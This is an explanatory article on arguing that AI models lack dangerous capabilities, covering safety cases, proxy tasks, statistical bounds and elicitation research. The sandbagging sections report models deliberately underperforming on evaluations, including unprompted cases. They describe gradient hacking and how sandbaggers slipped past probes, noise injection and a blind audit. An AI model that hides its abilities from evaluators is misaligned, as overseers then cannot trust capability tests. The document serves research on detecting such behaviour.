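# Arguing that an AI model lacks a capability from its structure rather than from testing

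## What it means to say a model cannot do something

In AI safety, an inability claim is a claim that a particular AI system cannot do a particular task, such as helping a novice produce a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. Developers make inability claims to justify releasing a system, and regulators have to decide whether to believe them. Most of the support for these claims comes from testing. Evaluators give the system the task or a harmless stand-in for it, try hard to get it to perform well, and report that it failed. Someone making a structural argument instead reasons from how the developer built the system, the data used to train it, or what researchers find inside it, and concludes that it cannot do the task, whether or not anyone has tried it.

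The plainest example is in a footnote to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which mostly discusses how test results could show that an AI system is unable to pursue hidden goals of its own. Balesni and colleagues note that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, can conclude without testing it that it cannot process audio. The example is trivial, as they say, but no equally short argument shows that a current model cannot plan a cyberattack. The difference comes from how such a model works.

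### How a language model works

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models since. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). The network then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest.

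Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and passes on the average of the values under those weights. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices and $d_k$ the length of a key, this is

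$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where softmax is the function that turns raw scores into weights. The layer's other part is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to pick the next token. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so each pass has the same number of sequential steps, however hard the question is. To write more than one token, the software adds the new token to the input and runs the network again. A model that writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before its answer, therefore gets many more passes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote.

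What the layers compute depends on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the network predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. GPT-2 was pretrained on 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes, according to *AudioLDM 2* (2023), a paper on generating sound. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on chosen examples to teach a task or a manner of answering. Some fine-tuning methods change all the weights, while others, such as LoRA, keep the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additions to them.

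### Why the audio argument works

GPT-2 accepts only tokens as input, so it cannot take in a sound wave directly. That nearly settles whether it can recognise speech, but somebody could write the wave out as digits and paste them into the prompt. Telephone-quality sound takes 8,000 measurements a second, and GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at once, so even at one token per measurement the prompt holds about an eighth of a second. There was also no reason for training on 40 gigabytes of web text to produce a network that recognises a spoken word in a column of numbers. The architecture rules out direct audio input and most of what could be done with digits, and the training data rules out the rest, which is presumably why Balesni and colleagues mention both.

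Planning a cyberattack has no comparable obstacle. The request and the plan are both text, and web text includes network manuals, incident reports and a great deal of code. Planning does not correspond to any one component whose absence would rule it out, and thousands of quite different outputs would count as success. A structural argument would have to show that nothing the model has learned can combine to produce any of them, and no theory of how learned pieces combine is good enough to show that. Balesni and colleagues also warn against relying on a missing affordance, meaning something the system has to act with, such as an input channel, a memory or a tool, because a sufficiently autonomous system might acquire it without its deployer intending it.

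### Capability and inability defined

"Can" needs a budget. Let $R$ be the set of everything that someone with stated resources could try: every prompt, fine-tuning run and set of tools, and every combination of them. Let $e$ be one item in that set, and let $s(M, e, T)$ be the rate at which system $M$ succeeds at task $T$ when someone sets it up in way $e$. For a required success rate $p$:

$$M \text{ can do } T \iff s(M,e,T) \ge p \text{ for some } e \in R$$

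$$M \text{ cannot do } T \iff s(M,e,T) < p \text{ for every } e \in R$$

A single setup in which a model succeeds proves that it has a capability, so a claim that it lacks the capability must hold for every setup in $R$, including those nobody has thought of. Elicitation is the search through $R$ for the setup that gets the best performance, and even a thorough test only samples from $R$. A structural argument is appealing because it is meant to cover all of $R$ at once.

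The inability claim gets stronger, and harder to support, as $R$ grows or $p$ falls. For many harms $p$ should be low. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can recognise a success. Harding and Sharadin (2024) similarly allow, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that how reliably a model must perform to count as having a capability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones a single instance may be cause for concern.

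The UK's AI Security Institute has measured part of the effect of $R$. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on standard benchmarks with far more tokens per attempt than evaluators usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the allowance from one million tokens to ten million increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which collects expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to five million added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a similar increase added 0.3 points. The gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the models themselves did not change, so "cannot solve this problem" was apparently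 true of some of them at a smaller allowance and false at a larger one.

Nobody has a principled way to choose the size of $R$. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) ties it to the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is always some further way to improve performance and that there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. So $R$ depends on a judgement about adversaries, and anyone who claims that a model cannot do something has to state that judgement.

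GPT-2 cannot process audio if $R$ contains only text prompts to the released model, but it can if $R$ includes replacing its input layer and training the modified model on sounds. In *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, Verma and Pilanci (2025) replaced GPT-2's token lookup with a layer that cuts a recording into short slices and maps each slice to a vector of the kind the first layer expects. They added a small output classifier, then trained the new parts, along with LoRA additions to the text-trained weights, on labelled sounds. The resulting model scored between 41.4% and 44.1% on FSD-50K, a collection of everyday sounds, depending on the size of GPT-2. A version that took in tokens from an audio compressor scored 66.7% to 68.9% at sorting one-second music clips into ten genres.

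The results in that paper are weaker than its title suggests, though. Networks that Verma and Pilanci trained from scratch, with roughly as many trainable weights, scored 40.4% on the everyday sounds and 63.1% on the music. GPT-2's pretraining on web text added between one and six points, so most of the accuracy came from the new training. This points to a difficulty with the definition. If $R$ is large enough, the definition counts every network as able to do everything, because fine-tuning can build the ability from nothing.

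A prompt can also make a model give a correct answer without doing the task. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asking for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without adding. They think practitioners' working definition of an ability, reliable success under some set of conditions, includes too many such coincidences. They propose instead that a model has an ability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying here means only that the output is best explained as directed at the task. For addition, this means that the output changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording changes.

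For safety purposes, the cruder definition is usually better, because a weapon recipe that a model has memorised is as dangerous as one it worked out. The coincidences are better handled through the budget $R$, which should include the work of solving the problem if someone has to solve it to write the prompt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a matching standard for removing a capability from a model, which is that restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. That is a sensible upper limit for $R$, because beyond it, success mostly reflects what the extra training can build rather than what the original model could do.

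### Four claims that share one word

"The model cannot do it" can mean any of four things. The strongest is that no setting of the weights would make a network of this design perform the task. Claims of this kind can be proved mathematically, and they belong to the study of expressivity, meaning the range of functions a network design can compute.

A weaker claim is that the task is infeasible at any realistic size, meaning that suitable weights exist, but only in a network larger than anyone could build. For example, a network that multiplied twenty-digit numbers by storing every product would need about $10^{40}$ entries. This rules out storing the products but not cleverer methods of multiplying, so an infeasibility claim has to cover every method.

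A still weaker claim, about learnability, is that the model is unlikely to have learned the task. Suitable weights exist for a model of this size, but the argument is that training on this data would not have found them. The last claim is that nobody has yet seen the model do the task, which only describes what observers have found so far.

The research literature distinguishes these senses of "cannot" better than public argument does, but it has not established how they relate. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) separates studies of expressivity from studies of trainability and surveys only the former. According to *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024), work on what transformers can express often overlooks whether they can learn it from data. In August 2026, another survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still listed connecting the theorems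 to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge.

This difference matters most when a model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes the weights but not the design, so a claim that holds for every setting of the weights still holds after any amount of fine-tuning. A claim that the model is unlikely to have learned something can stop being true after an afternoon's work. The audio example includes both kinds of claim. The unmodified network cannot take a microphone signal as input, whatever its weights are. But an eighth of a second of sound written as digits does fit in the prompt, so the claim there is only that GPT-2 never learned to interpret it.

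### Refusals, and the system around the model

A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still be able to. Developers fine-tune models to refuse such requests, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* collects evidence that this training is shallow, in that most of its effect lies in the first few tokens of the reply and a little more fine-tuning undoes it. Under the definition above, a model has the capability if some prompt or small fine-tuning run in $R$ overcomes its refusals. The same applies to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, likewise call a system unable to do something only if it is incapable "even absent any safeguards".

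Anyone who claims that a model cannot do something also has to specify what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as only the function from a list of tokens to a list of scores, and treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompts and any filters as conditions around it. They admit that this is largely a convention, but it makes a practical difference. *Prefix tuning for automated audio captioning* (2023) describes a system in which a separate network, trained to tag sounds, processes a recording. Mapping networks turn the result into vectors that are placed before GPT-2's text, and GPT-2 writes a caption. *AudioLDM 2* uses GPT-2 as one component of a program that generates sound. "GPT-2 cannot process audio" remains true of the released text model, but a regulator who took it as a description of either system would be misled.

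### The three premises

With the terms fixed, a structural argument for inability takes this form:

1. The system has property F.
2. Nothing with property F can do task T within budget R.
3. The system will keep property F for as long as it is in use.

Therefore, the system cannot do T within R while it is in use. The second premise is the bridging premise because it links a fact about how the system is made to a conclusion about what it can achieve.

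For GPT-2 and audio, F is the property of accepting at most 1,024 tokens of input and having been trained only on web text. Anyone can check the input limit in the released code, and the training data is documented. T is recognising what is in a recording. R is any text prompt to the released weights, with no other program helping to interpret the audio. The bridging premise rests on the arithmetic about samples and tokens, plus the judgement that training on web text does not enable a network to interpret waveforms. Because anyone can download GPT-2, the third premise depends on other people not changing the weights or attaching an audio encoder.

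R and the third premise are easy to confuse because both concern change. R covers what someone might do to get the task done, while the third premise covers what will happen to the system anyway, such as updates, new tools, and further training on users' conversations. If R includes replacing the input layer, as Verma and Pilanci did, the bridging premise is false, because a system that starts with F can lose it within the budget.

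Developers can often document the first premise and commit to the third. The bridging premise is a universal statement about systems, most of which nobody has built, so inspecting one system cannot establish it. Testing also depends on theory. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is already an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes some account of what it means to be capable at the task.

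### Where inability claims are used

Inability claims are mostly used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, railways and other industries also use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) supports the method but reports critics' complaint that it can give a false sense of assurance, and acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that it is effective.

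Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer might use into four categories, which they illustrate with a diamond and a robber. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber could steal it but does not (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security firm vouches for its safety (deference). Inability is the most comfortable of these because it requires neither guards nor trust in anyone's good behaviour. Their standard inability argument relies on the system failing proxy tasks after fine-tuning. But Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a safety case may contain, and a structural argument can provide evidence of that kind.

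The writer of a safety case must also write down R and the third premise. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case whose stated scope includes a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software that developers wrap around a model), plus additional training with about a tenth of the original pretraining compute. Once progress uses up those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

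Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as AI systems improved, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities. This has begun to happen in cybersecurity. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. McFadyen and colleagues report that by 2026 a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

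Narrower inability claims can still support part of a safety case, but the case then needs a step from "cannot do T" to "cannot cause the harm". For example, Balesni and colleagues argue, among other arguments they propose, that a system unable to reason about deceiving its overseers poses little risk from deception. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found a gap in an argument of this type, which assumed that every route to the harm requires stealth and situational awareness. The complete safety case, known as the RobotCorp case, closed the gap by examining each route separately and adding controls.

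## What testing can show, and how deliberate underperformance weakens it

Developers who release a model because it failed their tests for dangerous capabilities are making an inability argument, whether or not they write it down. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduces the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, makes this point about capability tests in general. Clymer and colleagues had already set out the premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

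1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker on the developer's behalf, has listed the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm, and real attackers would not find much better ones.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for those strategies. A system that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
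4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.

Proxy tasks are necessary because nobody can responsibly test whether a model will help finish a real bioweapon. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing instead whether it can answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. To find out whether a system could support itself on the internet, a developer might check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

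The Institute's template applies the same scheme to hacking. It divides the danger into risk models, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot carry out those is very unlikely to carry out harder ones. The proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

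### Objections and replies

No list of harmful strategies is complete. Outside attackers have more people and more time than a red team, and one of them may write better scaffolding. Clymer and colleagues accept this and ask only that the red team be competitive with the attackers the developer has in mind. The developer can also watch for advances in scaffolding and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous, but withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen or published the weights. Starting with the easiest risk models shortens the list, though the attack that is easiest for a person may not be the easiest for a language model.

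Proxy tasks can make a model look more or less capable than it is. If a proxy requires a skill that the real attack does not, a model may fail the proxy and still be able to carry out the attack. The Institute addresses this by justifying each proxy with expert judgement or by having people attempt it. The safest proxy is a step that every version of the attack requires, but few harmful projects have such a step, and showing that it is unavoidable means making a claim about every possible strategy.

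The least supported premise is that fine-tuning brings out all of a model's ability. Clymer and colleagues list several ways this can fail. The model may be able to do the task by a method that the training examples don't show, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the examples may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might also deliberately resist the training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce demonstrations of the task. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so it can only reinforce successes that the model happens to produce, and its failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. They concede that the conditions under which supervised fine-tuning works are not well understood.

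A system that keeps training on its conversations could learn things after testing that it lacked before. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers weapon-making steps it did not previously know. They propose continuing to test after release and forecasting ability from the amount of computing used in training.

Their more general reply to these objections is a margin of safety. If a system fails even much easier versions of the proxy tasks, moderate errors in the other premises do not matter. This reply becomes weaker as models improve. The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the danger threshold, because doubts about the proxies, the threshold and sandbagging then start to affect the conclusion.

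### What a run of failures can bound

The remaining premise, that the system failed, is the one evaluators observe directly, and the question there is how many failures are enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability $s$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-s)^n$. The largest $s$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

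$$(1-s)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the upper bound on its true success rate is about 1%, because a model with a rate of 1% or more would fail all 300 less than 5% of the time.

That is a weak guarantee against a persistent attacker. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% confident that someone who makes a hundred attempts has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding. The success rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.05%, and showing that takes roughly 5,800 consecutive failures. Few evaluators can run that many attempts at a task that takes hours.

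Attempts are often not independent, either. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts at each. If the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails at a given task, ten attempts provide little more information than one. The evaluators then have the equivalent of about 30 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 10%.

The bigger problem is that the bound covers only the kinds of setup the evaluators tried. In the notation of the earlier definition, they draw prompts and tools from some distribution $D$ over the budget $R$, so their failures limit an average:

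$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\big[s(M,e,T)\big] \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

An inability claim limits the maximum of $s(M,e,T)$ over the whole of $R$. The average can be tiny while the maximum is close to one. If a model does the task only when the prompt contains a particular 20-character password, it will fail every ordinary trial, whether evaluators run three hundred or three million. Good evaluators search for setups that work instead of sampling at random, so their failures are stronger evidence of inability than the formula implies, but there is no accepted way to calculate how much stronger.

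### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the best score anyone could have got within the budget. It can be large even without deliberate underperformance. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, gained 11.7 points on FrontierMath just by increasing the token allowance.

Fine-tuning on very little data can have a similar effect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single worked solution from a stronger model. A model with no hidden abilities gained ten percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A small Llama model from Meta gained ten points on a group of reasoning puzzles, and gained the same amount when the worked solution came from an unrelated programming test. One solution can hardly teach a model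 science, so these gains presumably came mostly from ability that the standard prompt had not brought out.

Taylor and colleagues chose the stage of training with the largest gain for each model, which inflates the figures. Tic-tac-toe scores rose to nearly 100%, but the opponent in that test always played the same way, so the model only had to copy the moves in the demonstration.

### Sandbagging

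*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation. This excludes accidental underperformance, but the strategy can be either the model's or that of its developer, who may want to avoid restrictions on release. Taylor and colleagues add a less sinister case, in which a developer tries to train a dangerous ability out of a model but only hides it.

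Experiments have shown that models can be made to underperform on chosen tests while working normally elsewhere. There is also some evidence that models do this without instruction. Tice and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored below its ability in order to be helpful, a goal it had acquired in training. In a setting of their own, Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, did something similar. Researchers had constructed both situations for the purpose, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

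Sandbagging breaks the premise that elicitation brings out whatever ability the system has, so failure on the proxy tasks no longer supports the conclusion that the system lacks the capability. More trials do not help, because a single cause produces all the failures and the 3/n bound then describes only the model's behaviour under test. A margin of safety does not help much either. A model that can lower its score can also lower it on easier versions of the task, so a wide margin may itself be a result of the underperformance.

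What a test can show then depends on whether evaluators can get the ability out of a model that is withholding it. Researchers have tried several methods of doing this on models they already knew had a hidden ability.

### Fine-tuning password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that perform well if the prompt contains a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers try to bring out the hidden ability without the password, then use the password to measure how much they missed. The main tests used models with about seven billion weights and covered writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

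On tasks that called for a long written answer, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and carries far less information than a full solution. Demonstrations in one subject often recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

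The method worked much less well without good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often fell well short of what they could do with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw in 2024 about Claude 3, which it had tested for weapons and hacking abilities after fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

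They also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can demonstrate the task but someone can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the ability at programming and at explaining errors, provided the locked model's visible performance was good enough to start from. The results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model so rarely produced a correct solution that there was little to reward.

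Fine-tuning on demonstrations is weaker evidence of inability for the most dangerous capabilities, because suitable demonstrations may be unavailable. A developer can easily find demonstrations of high-school mathematics, but none exist for an attack that no human expert knows how to carry out, and nobody should write them for some weapons. Fine-tuning is therefore least reliable for abilities beyond the testers' own, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge.

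A password is also a simple rule, and real hidden abilities may depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this worry on small networks of 18 million weights that had been locked from the start of training instead of afterwards. These networks could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues looked for a method that needs no demonstrations. They added random numbers to a model's weights, increasing their size over about a hundred steps, and measured the model's score at each step. This noise should make an ordinary model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, in which case the score rises before it falls.

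They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between about 1.2 and 10.3 for models told to do badly, where the increase was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Picking the best of some five hundred runs exaggerates the ratio, but it does so for both groups, so the comparison is fair. In the setting where Mistral Large underperformed without being told to, two of the noisy versions raised its score on 30 school mathematics problems from 66.6% to 100%.

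Noise also raised the scores of two password-locked models, to about three and five times their starting level.

The method worked less well in a later test, when Taylor and colleagues applied a version of it to two password-locked models of their own. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. This difference was statistically detectable but far too small and inconsistent for anyone to tell from it whether a particular model was sandbagging. Tice and colleagues had warned that noise might work less well on harder tasks, where the ability is as fragile as whatever is suppressing it.

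### A blind audit

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding capabilities. Evaluators do not know this, so Taylor and colleagues staged a game in which a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a small Llama model that the red team had made look larger by adding layers that do nothing.

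A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. For the first 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal vectors. For another 80 hours, they could also fine-tune the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model, with evidence that a referee could follow.

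In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. They gave all three benign models at least a 90% probability of deliberately underperforming, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was underperforming. The probes had flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

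Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration then exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply across many tests, and cleared one of the benign models. But the blue team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking exercises. Fine-tuning on other tasks did not raise Oak's score on those exercises, so the team lowered their suspicion of Oak to 49%. They finished with two correct out of five, which is still worse than guessing.

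Later analysis showed that one demonstration of a hacking exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password that was supposed to reveal Oak's full ability raised it by only 13. So even the red team, which had built Oak, underestimated its ability.

Taylor and colleagues distinguish between detecting sandbagging and removing it. Fine-tuning on the task removed sandbagging in both models, but it was unreliable for detection because it sometimes raised the scores of benign models too. A claim that a model lacks a capability requires only that any sandbagging be removed. If a model still scores low after a developer fine-tunes it on correct demonstrations of the task, it hardly matters whether it was sandbagging before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a routine precaution for now.

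The recommendation has limits. The demonstrations had to come from the same task, since Oak did not respond to those from other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, lowered their scores on most tests. The two games together involved ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate an error rate. Taylor and colleagues also think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

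In the game, the red team could not enter a benign model that had lost more than five points on any test during its preparation. Taylor and colleagues say they needed this rule because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had really lost an ability.

### Looking for signs in the answers and the reasoning

Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice tests to detect patients who feign memory loss. A patient who does not know the answers will score at about chance, so one who scores well below chance must know many of them and be avoiding them. A person guessing on a hundred four-option questions should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting ten or fewer is below one in a thousand.

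*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested whether below-chance scores would reveal underperformance in small language models instructed to underperform. They did not, because the models did not pick out the right answer and avoid it. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, had instead favoured particular positions in the list of options. An evaluator could look for that pattern, but the follow-up acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the spread of answers of a weaker one. Cedar, which imitated a real weaker model, got past a team that was looking for this kind of evidence.

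Reading the model's chain of thought is a more direct way to look for deliberate underperformance. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it had another AI review the model's reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied on a checklist of assurances from OpenAI that the results were not misleading. Even this mostly behavioural assessment therefore needed evidence other than test scores.

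*Propensities Please* (2026) observes that sandbagging is hard to measure because it means performing below an ability that may be unknown. Its test counts an answer as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and an AI judge, after reading the whole transcript including the reasoning, finds that the model gave it deliberately. The test would miss a model that decided to fail without writing that down. Probes do not depend on written reasoning, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that their results vary between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

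### Testing in late 2026

Even without deliberate underperformance, a test can put an upper limit on what a model can do only if the model fails part of it, and the strongest models now fail very little.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving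 exponentially.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones no longer separated strong models from one another. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that relatively few tasks in its previous collection were beyond the latest models. This shortage of hard tasks made estimates for those models very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Someone forecasting progress can use the middle of that range, but a claim that the model cannot do long projects has to be based on the top, which is more than eight working days.

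The estimates also depend on how statisticians process the results, especially as AI systems come to solve most of the test tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor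 of 2.3 either way. A claim that a model can't do something depends on the limit of that model's ability, which is much less well established than the trend.

Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. Timing two specialists as they each complete fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the tasks will not stay difficult for long.

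METR has also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are real failures, so they can support a claim of inability. But the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Tasks like these need human graders, so evaluators can run only a few of them, and a few failures do little to establish an upper limit on a model's ability.

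There is evidence that checkable tasks make models look more capable than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. When arguing that a model lacks a capability, overestimating it is less dangerous than underestimating it, because a model that fails a tidy exercise will probably fail the messy version too. But this evidence doesn't justify dismissing a success. The internal figures also don't set an upper limit on capability, because they describe ordinary use, in which presumably nobody was trying to get the best possible performance.

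### When nobody can rule a capability out

An inability argument fails once the evidence no longer rules out the capability, even if no one has shown that the model has it. This is why developers set some thresholds well below the point of danger, as early warnings.

The automation of AI research is a recent case. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that by the autumn, Anthropic had stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires capabilities to be improving twice as fast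 as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of automation. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed this second threshold.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two is well inside that interval, so although the threshold and the estimate use different baselines, the estimate cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's investigators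 found most informative, so outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

METR was estimating whether AI had already accelerated research at one company, and that estimate is a different kind of evidence from a failed proxy task. Such a measurement can confirm a capability only after people have begun to use it, which is too late to help decide whether to release the model.

### Evidence that does not need the model's cooperation

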